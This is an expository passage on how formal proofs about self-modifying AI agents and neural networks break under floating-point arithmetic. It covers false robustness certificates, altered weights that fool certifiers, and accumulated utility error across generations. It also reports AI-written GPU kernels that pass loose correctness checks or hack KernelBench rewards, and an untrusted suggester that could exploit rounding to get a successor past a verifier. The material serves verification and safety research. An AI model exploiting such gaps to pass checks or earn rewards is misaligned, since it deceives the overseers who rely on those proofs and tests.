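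In the case that Trail of Bits reported, the kernel was sound, but the compiled code did not do what the definition required. The fourth premise was therefore false, and the discrepancy let native_decide prove a false theorem. The stalled counter fails even with a perfect kernel and compiler.

### Which properties survive the change of number type

Some properties do not depend on numbers. In the suggester-verifier agent, a command from the suggester reaches the outside world only if the verifier has accepted a proof that the command is no worse than a default. This restriction depends on which code can call which other code, so it holds in floating point as well as over the reals. The claim being proved usually does involve numbers, so a successor can keep its structural guarantee while its numerical guarantee fails.

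Numerical claims proved over the real numbers often still hold in machine arithmetic if they have slack. Suppose a proof shows that a motor's force never exceeds 99 newtons, the safe limit is 100, and rounding changes the calculated force by at most 0.01. The force in the running program then never exceeds 99.01. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) applies this approach to control software by first verifying a property as if the program had infinite precision, then replacing it with one that allows for floating-point error. The slack has to cover the largest possible error, so it doesn't protect against overflow.

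*Strict inequalities near zero* leave little or no room for rounding error. The real number (1 + 2⁻³⁰) − 1 is positive, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, and a program that divides by it gets infinity. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) reports that Daisy, a tool that calculates bounds on rounding errors, checked that a denominator's range excluded zero over the reals, but not in floating point. With large enough rounding errors, the floating-point range could still include zero.

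*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) contains a worked example. In its system, a language model proposes hypotheses, and a program decides which to count as discoveries. To limit the share of false discoveries, the program keeps a budget called wealth. Each test spends some of the wealth, and each discovery earns some back. Over the reals, no test spends more than the wealth available, but in 64-bit arithmetic the same rule can overspend by 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ at the second step. This happens because the weights that divide the starting wealth between the two steps add up to exactly 1 in floating point, so nothing is left over to absorb the rounding.

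An overdraft of that size would hardly affect the statistics, but the real-number theorem excludes any overdraft, and later code may depend on that. The paper offers two repairs, both with machine-checked proofs. The simpler one spends the calculated amount or the remaining wealth, whichever is smaller. The other keeps the rule unchanged but requires the weights to always leave at least 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ of wealth unassigned, which ensures that the rule never overspends in up to 10,000 steps. This margin is trillions of times larger than the observed overdraft because the proof has to allow for rounding errors that build up over 10,000 steps. The system's own settings leave 8.5 and 42 times the required margin.

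Some conditions in the same system need no repair. For example, the threshold for a test may depend only on earlier results, and each test must use its own data. These conditions concern which functions run and what data they can access. The paper proves its statistical theorems over the reals in Lean and its floating-point results in SPARK, a programming language for verified software. Both sets of proofs concern the same formula, but no machine-checked refinement connects them.

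A few inequalities that hold over the reals also hold in floating point, with no slack needed. If g lies between 0 and 1 and w is not negative, then w − gw is never negative over the reals. The same is true in floating point because rounding preserves order, so the computed gw cannot exceed w. The result carries over because it requires only that w − gw not be negative, which is weaker than requiring it to be positive.

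Exact equalities usually fail as soon as a calculation rounds. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1, so a rule that stops a process when the total equals 1 will not fire. Even x = x is not a theorem, since it is false when x is NaN. The Java case study found that the verification tool Sireum/Kiasan "proved" that 0.0 equals 1.0, while another tool, KeY, could not prove that 0.0 equals itself. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* observes that it is extremely easy to build an unsound analysis tool by accident, for instance by starting from an inaccurate model of floating-point operations.

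*Termination*, the property that a program eventually stops, can be lost or gained when machine arithmetic replaces exact arithmetic. The standard proof uses a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every round of a loop and cannot fall forever. For the shutdown rule, this is the number of steps remaining, 20,000,000 minus the counter. Over the natural numbers it falls to 0, but with the 32-bit floating-point counter it stops falling at 3,222,784.

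David, Kroening and Lewis (2014), in *Unrestricted Termination and Non-Termination Arguments for Bit-Vector Programs*, give several short loops of this kind. One subtracts 1 from x for as long as x is positive. It always ends over the reals, but in floating point it runs forever if x starts large enough for the subtraction to have no effect. Another repeatedly halves x for as long as x is positive. Over the reals x stays positive and the loop never ends, but in floating point x eventually rounds to 0 and the loop ends.

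Fixed-width integers cause the same trouble. A loop that adds 1 to x while x is positive never ends over the integers, but on a machine whose signed integers wrap round, x overflows to a negative number and the loop stops. David and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, a loop that adds 1 to both i and j as long as i < M or j < N. Suppose all four are 8-bit unsigned integers, with M = N = 255, i = 255 and j = 254. Over the integers, the loop ends after one pass. On the machine, that pass takes i to 0 and j to 255. From then on i is always one ahead of j modulo 256, so they are never both 255 and the loop never ends. According to the paper, most termination provers of the time treated machine integers and floating-point numbers as mathematical integers and reals.

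*Claims about all inputs* depend on the worst input. A typical claim is that a neural network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of a given one. The proof may show that the correct label has the highest score everywhere in that region, but at some points its lead may be only a billionth, and rounding can reverse it there. In *TorchLean*, which presents a system for verifying neural networks in Lean, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn that people can prove a property of one object while the deployed system executes another. The differences they list include rounding, overflow, underflow, NaN and infinities. Researchers have demonstrated such failures on actual neural networks.

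### Errors that accumulate over generations

Self-modification adds a difficulty that ordinary programs don't have, because the agent repeatedly decides whether to replace itself. Suppose each generation calculates a utility for itself and for a candidate successor, and installs the candidate if its utility is not lower. In exact real arithmetic, the utility can never fall, however many generations there are. The following derivation, which has no published source, shows how small errors in the calculation affect this theorem.

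Let U(s) be the true utility of design s, a fixed real number. Let V_k(s) be the value that generation k computes for it, and suppose that every computed value is within e of the true one. Generation k has design s_k, and it installs s_(k+1) if

V_k(s_(k+1)) ≥ V_k(s_k).

Suppose first that every generation uses the same evaluator, V. Each accepted design scores at least as high as the one before, so the last design scores at least as high as the original. Therefore

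U(s_n) ≥ V(s_n) − e ≥ V(s_0) − e ≥ U(s_0) − 2e.

The total true loss is at most 2e for any number of generations. Small losses cannot build up indefinitely, because they would eventually show in the scores.

If each generation brings its own evaluator, the same reasoning applies only to one step at a time:

U(s_(k+1)) ≥ V_k(s_(k+1)) − e ≥ V_k(s_k) − e ≥ U(s_k) − 2e.

The next generation scores s_(k+1) with a different evaluator and may get a lower number than its parent. After n generations, the bound on the total loss is 2ne. With e = 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, and n = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1.9, which guarantees nothing if utilities range from 0 to 1. With a single evaluator, the bound would be about 0.0000019.

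A successor can have a new evaluator but the same goal. It might add the same terms in another order or use a smaller number format to save time, and either change can alter the computed values without changing U. If the hardware regroups sums from run to run, even an unchanged program may give the same design different scores, so it does not count as a single evaluator.

These are worst-case bounds. To lose 1.9, the agent would have to accept a million candidates in a row that were each worse by the full 2e. Every evaluator would have to score the current design e too low and the candidate e too high, so that the two scores tied and the rule accepted the candidate. If the true changes were instead independent, no larger than 2e and zero on average, the total change after a million generations would typically be no more than about 0.002. If most candidates were real improvements, the agent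 would gain. But an agent that searches through many candidates and installs the highest-scoring one will tend to pick designs that its evaluator overrates, so the errors may not average out.

The remedy is to require a computed gain of at least 2e. Errors in the two scores can exaggerate a gain by at most 2e, so an accepted change never lowers the true score, and a chain of any length loses nothing. However, the agent may reject real improvements. A true gain of 3e, for example, can appear as a computed gain of only e. The agent is certain to accept a candidate only if the true gain is at least 4e. It can accept some of the improvements it would otherwise reject by combining several small ones into one candidate. Any rounding error from subtracting the two scores must also be included in the margin.

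An alternative that takes less work is to keep the old score. Each generation enters the next comparison with the score its parent computed for it, instead of scoring itself again. The recorded scores can then never fall, so the total loss is at most 2e even if every generation has a new evaluator. This works only if the true utility of a design stays the same and each generation can store the score exactly. Schmidhuber's utility function depends on the current state, so an old score would soon be out of date.

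| Rule | Worst total loss after n generations | With e = 2⁻²⁰ and n = 10⁶ | True gains the agent may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator throughout, accept if not lower | 2e | 0.0000019 | below 2e |
| New evaluator each generation, accept if not lower | 2ne | 1.9 | below 2e |
| New evaluator each generation, computed gain of at least 2e | 0 | 0 | below 4e |
| New evaluator each generation, recorded score for the current design | 2e | 0.0000019 | below 2e |

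The Gödel machine acts on a proof that one utility is higher than the other, so it does not compare computed scores. The derivation would still apply to it if the machine's axioms treated a utility calculated in floating point as the true utility.

### When the utility is not a number

The bounds assume that every computed utility is within e of the true one, which excludes NaN and infinity. Suppose an evaluator divides a candidate's successes by its completed trials, and a broken candidate completes none. The result is 0/0, which is NaN. The agent might then use either of these rules:

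- Reject the candidate if new < old, and otherwise install it.
- Accept the candidate if new ≥ old, and otherwise keep the present version.

The rules "reject if lower" and "accept if not lower" are equivalent for real numbers. But any ordering comparison with a NaN is false, so under "reject if lower" the agent installs a broken candidate whose score is NaN. If the successor still works well enough to consider candidates of its own, and its own score is still NaN, it will accept every one of them. Under "accept if not lower", the agent keeps its present version, provided the programmer writes the condition as new ≥ old. Writing it as "not (new < old)" would let the candidate through, because that condition is true for a NaN.

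If the present version has a finite score, a successor whose score overflows to plus infinity passes both rules, as well as the rule that requires a computed gain of 2e. The agent should therefore check that both scores are finite before it compares them.

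## Whether rounding errors are too small to matter

A practical engineer might reply that rounding errors are far too small to affect anything a proof is likely to establish. Rounding changes the result of a single 32-bit operation by at most one part in about 17 million. Neural networks mostly compute sums of products, and in a sum of n products, each product is rounded at most n times. Unless something overflows or underflows, the total error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 784 pixels of a small image, n × 2⁻²⁴ is about 0.005%, and the actual error is usually smaller because individual errors partly cancel. Proofs tend to leave a larger margin than this, such as the one newton between the proved maximum and the safe limit in the earlier motor example.

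If the engineer is right, a parent agent could nearly always assume that a property that holds in idealised arithmetic also holds in machine arithmetic. The best evidence comes from neural networks that researchers verified in real arithmetic and then ran in floating point. These networks do not modify themselves, but they perform very large numbers of floating-point operations, and an optimisation process chose their weights (the constants that determine what a network computes), as would probably be true of a successor.

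### What a robustness certificate proves

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Changes too slight for a person to notice can alter its answer, so researchers try to prove that no such change exists near a given image. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, defines an image x as robust at radius ε if

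for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x′ the same class as x.

A *robustness certificate* guarantees that a classifier assigns the same class to every image within a set radius of a given image. The distance can be the Euclidean distance, as in Murray's work, or the largest change to any single pixel. The region contains far too many images to test one by one. The certificate does not guarantee that the class is correct.

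In principle, a *complete* verifier either proves an image robust or returns a nearby image with a different class. An *incomplete* verifier calculates a cautious bound, which is quicker, but it fails to certify some images that are robust.

One cautious bound uses a *Lipschitz constant*. Call the winning score's lead over a rival the margin. A Lipschitz constant L for the margin is a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. The verifier certifies the image if

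margin > L · ε

for every rival class. With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so at least 0.5 is left. A rounding error of a millionth is irrelevant to that image. It would matter only if the lead left over were about a millionth too. L is also usually an overestimate, which adds further slack.

Nearly all verifiers of both kinds assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. A certificate is false if the network, when run on an actual machine, gives a different class to some image inside the region.

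### Images at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were by their own account the first to look for false certificates systematically. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. They trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In their main experiment they left the trained weights alone and chose only the images, in three steps:

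1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it. The aim was that a further reduction in brightness of one ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the permitted region where the original class has the smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, keep those that reduce the lead, and repeat until the network changes its answer or 1,000 rounds have passed.

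The third step works because the network's output is largely noise at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the scores jumped erratically. In exact arithmetic they would have followed a straight line, since no neuron switched on or off.

They tried 32 images from each collection on five implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. They refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases.

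| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, GPU | 7 | 25 |

All five implementations compute the same function over the reals, and all used the same weights and certificates. The Winograd method is faster but makes larger rounding errors, and it did worst on both collections. For 18 of the 82 refuted certificates, the third step was unnecessary because the network, when run, already gave the image from the second step a different class.

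The attack's success rate of 82 in 320 applies to images that Jia and Rinard had altered until the verifier could only just certify them, so it does not estimate how often certificates for ordinary images are false. An incomplete verifier called CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. It was therefore conservative enough to avoid every certificate that the attack depended on.

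Jia and Rinard argue that claiming slightly less than the verifier proved, such as a radius of 0.09999 after a proof for 0.1, doesn't solve the problem, because nothing limits how far the certified radius can be from the true one. For example, MIPVerify has returned NaN for some networks after other researchers removed part of the networks' weights. A verifier as conservative as CROWN isn't guaranteed to be right either. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights as well as the input, they produced a network that CROWN certified, then found inputs that changed the network's classification in all five implementations.

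### Bounds that depend on the order of addition

Some verifiers allow for rounding, but only in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its guarantee holds for the network computed in real arithmetic, even though the verifier uses floating point. It has *practical soundness* if its guarantee holds for the network as it runs on its actual hardware and software. If the order of operations can vary from run to run, a practically sound bound must include every output those orders could produce.

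Many verifiers calculate their bounds with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. The machine's result is guaranteed to lie between them only if the verifier and the machine add in a compatible order.

The numbers 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 sum to exactly 1. If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, every step is exact and its interval contains only 1. A machine that uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and adds 2⁵³ and 1 first gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier uses the same order as the machine, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results.

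Szász and colleagues prove the general version for sums. The interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. If the verifier uses the order that gives the machine's lowest result, the interval's lower limit is no higher than that result, and likewise for the highest result and the upper limit. But if the machine may add in any order, then for some inputs and some verifier order, the interval leaves out a result the machine could produce. The proof covers every IEEE rounding mode. A related method that carries symbolic expressions through the network and widens the intervals has the same weakness.

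A verifier could in principle look for the worst order and use it. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find it. Trying every order is infeasible for long sums, since even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast on every input, but they have not proved it. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it only describes the real-number network more accurately. If the machine always uses one known order, interval arithmetic that follows this order at the machine's precision gives a practically sound bound.

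To test existing tools, researchers built networks that behave differently under different arithmetic. Each network classified 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly under some conditions, and for all but one, accuracy fell to 0.11% under others. One network, run on a GPU with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, scored 98.11% when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

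The paper tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, on 100 images and four of these networks. Every configuration missed the abnormal behaviour of at least two networks. Six recognised it only in the easiest network, and the other four also recognised it in a harder one. The paper attributes those four extra detections to luck, since the propositions show that these methods offer no guarantee.

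Of the two networks that every configuration missed, one is stronger evidence of danger. It misbehaves when it runs at a different precision from the verifier's, such as 32 bits instead of 64, which is a common situation for a network. The other needs an unusual order of addition, and it behaved normally in all eight environments that the researchers tried. They still count it as a failure because nobody can list every order that a complicated system might use. That standard is reasonable for a proof, but it gives little indication of how often such an order would occur.

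### Trained weights and altered weights

Murray tested whether certificates are false for ordinary images and ordinary weights, which neither experiment shows. The test used an incomplete certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which is formally proved correct and calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The three networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a collection of clothing images), ran in 32-bit floating point.

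Murray first looked for any false certificate, however artificial, and stopped after finding 30 for each network. All of them were at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the standard radii for these networks are at least 70,000 times larger. The gap was much smaller when the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, where the search found false certificates at radii of up to 9 × 10⁻³. The standard radii are less than 40 times larger than that.

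The next search used unmodified test images at the standard radii, and required the nearby images to have whole-number pixel values, as in an ordinary image file. It found no false certificates. It could have missed some, but there is good reason to expect few or none. Rounding errors can refute a certificate only if the errors for the two images together exceed the slack left by the check plus the amount by which the Lipschitz constant overestimates the network's sensitivity. In these networks the errors are tiny and usually smaller than the slack. So for ordinary weights at 32-bit precision, the engineer's objection holds up well.

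Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The change adds large quantities inside the network and subtracts them at the end. With real numbers, these quantities cancel, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active, but in floating point their rounding errors remain. Those errors are proportional to the absolute values of the products in a sum, which can be enormous even if the sum is small. The gap between the network's real-number and floating-point outputs became about a million times larger.

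| Network | Radius | False certificates, trained weights | False certificates, altered weights | Share of all certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | none found | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | none found | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | none found | 370 | 7.9% |

The counts are minimums, since the search is incomplete. Murray rechecked every pair of images in exact arithmetic. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% for the original, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. Nothing about their accuracy would have made a user suspicious. The certifier gave no warning either, because the change leaves the Lipschitz constants exactly as they were and the margins almost unchanged. (Murray's own certifier adds a bound on rounding error to the check, and it rejects every one of these false certificates.)

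The size of the rounding error therefore depends heavily on who or what chose the weights. Ordinary training kept it tiny, but someone who wanted a large error could produce one without losing accuracy or certificates. An estimate based on typical networks is valid only for networks produced by a similar process.

For self-modifying agents, this matters to the suggester-verifier design, which is attractive because nobody needs to trust the suggester. Jia and Rinard imagine a similar arrangement, in which a system accepts an untrusted network because the network's robustness has been verified. If the verifier checks a theorem about real numbers, the suggester has the same freedom as Murray had. It can propose a successor for which the theorem is true but the rounding error is large. The suggester must then be trusted at least not to exploit the machine's arithmetic.

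### Whether optimisation finds such weights

Murray, like Szász and colleagues, set out to mislead a verifier. A suggester might instead simply search for whatever scores highest. The risk then depends on whether such a search would come across programs that exploit the machine's arithmetic.

Whether rounding errors matter probably depends on the search method. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which uses derivatives to work out how each weight affects the score and then adjusts all the weights slightly. These derivatives come from the formulas for the real-number network, so they don't reflect the benefit of a useful rounding error. Other methods run each candidate, record its score and favour the changes that raised it. That score reflects everything the machine did, including rounding.

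OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) compares real and floating-point arithmetic in networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add constants. Over the real numbers, any number of such layers is equivalent to one. In floating point, the equivalence fails near zero because TensorFlow, the machine learning library used in the experiment, replaced subnormal results (those below 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude) with zero in most of its operations.

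An example from the post shows how much a sum can change when small results become 0. The numbers are 2.5, −1.6 and 1, all in units of 2⁻¹²⁶, and their exact sum is 1.9. If the machine adds from left to right, it first gets 0.9, which becomes 0, and the answer is 1. If it adds the last two numbers first, it gets −0.6, which also becomes 0, and the answer is 2.5.

Gradient descent brought the network to 94% accuracy on MNIST training images and 92% on test images. Evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes the weights and moves in the directions that score better, reached over 99% on training images and 96.7% on test images with the same network when its internal values were small enough to underflow. According to OpenAI, accuracy improved because the search used underflow to compute functions that a linear network cannot.

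A real-number theorem about this network would be badly wrong. Over the reals, for example, the scores for an image halfway between two others are the average of their scores. The running network is more accurate because it breaks rules like this one. But Jakob Foerster, who wrote the post, divided the network's internal values by 2¹²⁵ to bring them into the range where underflow occurs. The experiment shows that optimisation will use the machine's arithmetic when it is useful and accessible, but not that optimisation would have moved an ordinary network into that range.

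*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, describes a case without such help. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

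The evolved programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store. The number rolled over, and the simulator sometimes calculated a force of zero, which earned a perfect score. The anecdote's title attributes this to floating-point overflow, but IEEE floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, and rolling over is typical of fixed-width integers. Perhaps the simulator converted the force to an integer, though the account doesn't cover this.

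Here the fault was in the evaluator, whereas in Foerster's experiment the network itself relied on underflow. Assuming exact real-number arithmetic, one could have proved that a perfect score implies a gentle landing. That theorem would have held for the simulator as designed but not for the program that actually ran, and the search found the discrepancy within a few generations because the scoring rewarded it.

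Other stories in the collection sound similar but were not caused by rounding. Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures gained free energy by twitching small body parts, which exploited errors in how the simulator advanced time in steps. Exact arithmetic would have produced the same errors with the same method and steps. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising or instructive, so the collection shows that such exploits happen but not how often.

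None of these searches had to produce a proof. Murray's unaltered networks come closest to a test of search combined with verification, because they were trained for certified robustness, though with gradients. No false certificates turned up at the standard radii. Coding agents that edit their own code are more like Feldt's system, since they run each new version and keep the ones that score well. But rounding might not affect those scores, in which case selection would not favor versions that exploit it. None of these studies applied such a search to successors that must also pass a real-number verifier, so the likelihood of false certificates there is unknown.

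### AI-written numerical kernels

Some AI systems already rewrite the numerical code on which AI models run. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary coding agent of the same name, which uses language models to change a program and keeps improving the versions that score well. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the agent made one version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. FlashAttention is a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor or similar chip. It computes attention, a central operation in most current language models.

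A faster kernel usually regroups sums, so its output differs slightly from the old kernel's even if both are correct. A test that required bit-for-bit agreement would reject nearly every legitimate improvement. Proving that the two kernels compute the same function is also difficult. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to kernels for computing on encrypted data, automatic checking of functional equivalence is an unsolved research problem. In that project, a human programmer reviewed the best program before adding it to the library.

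Benchmarks replace proof with a numerical tolerance. KernelBench, the most widely used one, runs a new kernel and a trusted reference on a few random inputs and accepts the kernel if, for every output,

|new − reference| ≤ t + t · |new|,

where t is 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats. If the correct outputs are much smaller than t, almost any small number passes. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output consisting entirely of zeros passes on 4 of the 60 problems that they examined in 16-bit arithmetic, and on 2 in 32-bit arithmetic.

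Two incorrect AI-written kernels passed the correctness check in the researchers' own experiments. The task was softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average correct output is about 0.0000025, thousands of times smaller than the check's tolerance. One kernel applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers regarded it as their best result. The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of the output and appeared to run 283 times faster than the baseline. The researchers investigated it because that speed was physically impossible.

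Both kernels would be just as wrong with exact arithmetic, so rounding did not cause the errors. It contributed indirectly, because the tolerance, which exists only to allow for rounding, was loose enough to hide a much bigger error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing the error with the size of the correct output, measuring how much of the output the kernel has written, and testing known properties such as rows that add up to 1. Any of these checks would have caught both kernels. It is easy to set a tolerance too loosely. The first draft of their own benchmark included a problem whose largest output was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

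Nobody had trained the models in that case to pass the test. Flaws in such a test matter more when developers use it as a training reward. *Kevin* (2025) trained a language model to write kernels by rewarding it for success on KernelBench. The original test program could give a new kernel the block of memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, because the memory already held the correct values for the rest. The paper describes its changes to the benchmark as crucial for reducing *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task.

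Better tests help but leave gaps. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, compared kernels with a 64-bit reference on inputs of many sizes. One faulty softmax kernel passed all 10 trials with convenient sizes, such as 256, but failed 6 of 10 with awkward ones. The method caught all nine faulty kernels in the main test and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar planted the faults, so the result does not indicate how often AI-written kernels contain faults.

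*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two language models to review 453 kernels written by five models. All of the kernels had passed hidden tests on four kinds of input and still ran faster than the baseline. The audit confirmed six remaining hacks, about 1.3%. That rate is low for a benchmark but very high for a long series of self-modifications, each of which has to be right.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) criticises relying on a chosen tolerance and grades kernels against a full-precision calculation of the answer. Its verdicts differed from those of the standard check 1,487 times in one direction and 14 in the other. The paper concludes that the standard check is weak mainly because of what it tests, and less because of where it sets the threshold. But the paper's method is still testing, so it covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

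The agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) wrote FlashAttention kernels for two generations of Nvidia processors. The version for the newer generation is about 10,200 lines long. Existing human-written kernels served as the standard of correctness, and a slow but general kernel handled any case the new code did not yet cover. This fallback resembles the default command in the suggester-verifier design, except that comparison with another floating-point program replaces the proof.

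An agent that replaces only its kernels keeps the same design over the reals, so its real-number theorems apply to the successor without new proofs. The successor's certificates may still be less reliable. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, changing only the convolution method raised the number of false certificates on CIFAR-10 from 6 to 25 out of 32. Their random search refuted every certificate with a remaining lead below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance is more than 100 times larger than that. A new kernel could therefore pass the equivalence test and still change the answer for an image certified under the old kernel.

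## Proving theorems about the machine arithmetic itself

One way to make a theorem apply to a running successor is to prove it about the numbers the machine uses. If the successor's design already uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, the proof doesn't have to carry over from one number type to another, so the third premise of the four-premise argument no longer applies. Logic can define these numbers as easily as natural numbers, because each one is a finite string of bits. People have tried this approach on numerical software and neural networks, but none of those systems modifies itself.

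### A learning system verified over the reals

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, a machine learning system built in Lean and proved correct. Certigrad trains models that include random steps. It uses random samples to estimate the gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters. The main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over all the random choices equals the true gradient.

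A small example in the paper shows how a proof exposes mistakes. The softplus function is log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean reduces the problem to the equation

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written, and with that formula the proof succeeds.

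These proofs are about real numbers. To run Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues replaced every real number with a floating-point number, and they acknowledge that this "technically invalidates the specification". They argue that numerical errors are well understood and different in kind from the mathematical and programming errors that their method removes. They also used Eigen, an unverified library, for matrix operations. In practice, Certigrad trained a model on MNIST as effectively as TensorFlow did and took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

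The corrected softplus derivative can still fail, as a short calculation shows. At x = 100, eˣ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for 32-bit floating point. The numerator and denominator both overflow to infinity, and the machine returns NaN. The true answer is 1 to more than 40 decimal places. Over the reals, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the same function, and the machine correctly gets 1 from it. A proof over the reals gives no reason to prefer either formula. (In 64-bit arithmetic the first one fails too, but only once x reaches about 710.)

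### Definitions instead of axioms

It is risky to declare a type of floating-point numbers and assume the usual laws of arithmetic for it. Selsam and colleagues warn that one false axiom can be enough to prove anything. For example, "x/x = 1 for every x" implies that 0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Assuming associativity in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic also makes 0 = 1 provable, because (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ is 0 and 2⁵³ + (1 − 2⁵³) is 1. From 0 = 1, one could then prove that any successor is safe.

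An early draft of Certigrad used axioms with missing conditions. Selsam and colleagues considered this tolerable for a while, because a developer who isn't trying to cheat is very unlikely to exploit such an axiom by accident. That reasoning doesn't apply to an untrusted suggester.

The safer course is to define floating-point arithmetic and prove its laws. Flocq, a library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond for the proof assistant Coq, does this by treating a number format as a grid of points on the real line. For a nonzero real number x, let e be the integer for which 2^(e−1) ≤ |x| < 2^e. A function φ sets the spacing of the grid in that region to 2^φ(e). Rounding is then

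R(x) = rnd(x / 2^φ(e)) · 2^φ(e),

where rnd rounds to a whole number. If φ is constant, the grid is evenly spaced and the format is fixed point. With φ(e) = e − p, it is floating point with p binary digits. Taking the larger of e − p and a fixed minimum adds the subnormal numbers.

Suppose p = 3 and x = 0.1. Since 0.1 lies between 2⁻⁴ and 2⁻³, e is −3 and the spacing is 2⁻⁶. Dividing 0.1 by the spacing gives 6.4, which rounds to 6, so R(0.1) = 6/64 = 0.09375.

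This definition turns questions about rounding into questions about whole numbers. A theorem proved for every suitable φ holds for both fixed point and floating point, so one proof covers many formats. But the grid has no largest number, so R cannot overflow, and a complete account of the machine has to add infinities and NaN.

### FloatLib

FloatLib, a Lean library by George and colleagues, builds on Flocq's approach and starts from strings of bits, each of which decodes to a finite number, an infinity or NaN. The specification of each operation is a reference version that decodes the inputs, computes the exact result, rounds it once and encodes the rounded result as bits.

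The reference version is easy to reason about but slow, because the exact intermediate numbers can be very long. FloatLib therefore includes faster implementations, each packaged with a proof that

run = spec.

Both sides are functions, so the equation covers every possible input, including infinities and NaN. Any theorem about the specification therefore also holds for the fast version. For 8-bit formats, the fast version of an operation on two numbers can be a table of all 65,536 results. The library chooses an implementation by its estimated speed, and a bad estimate wastes time but cannot change an answer.

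One of the division routines works like the suggester-verifier agent. A fast algorithm proposes a quotient q and a remainder r for n divided by d. The library accepts them only if qd + r = n and 0 ≤ r < d, conditions that only one pair of whole numbers can meet. If the check fails, the library uses a slower divider that has its own correctness proof, so the fast algorithm doesn't need to be proved correct.

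The equation run = spec doesn't mention real numbers. Another theorem makes that connection. Write x ⊕ y for the encoded sum and val(x) for the real number that x represents. If x, y and x ⊕ y are all finite, then

val(x ⊕ y) = R(val(x) + val(y)).

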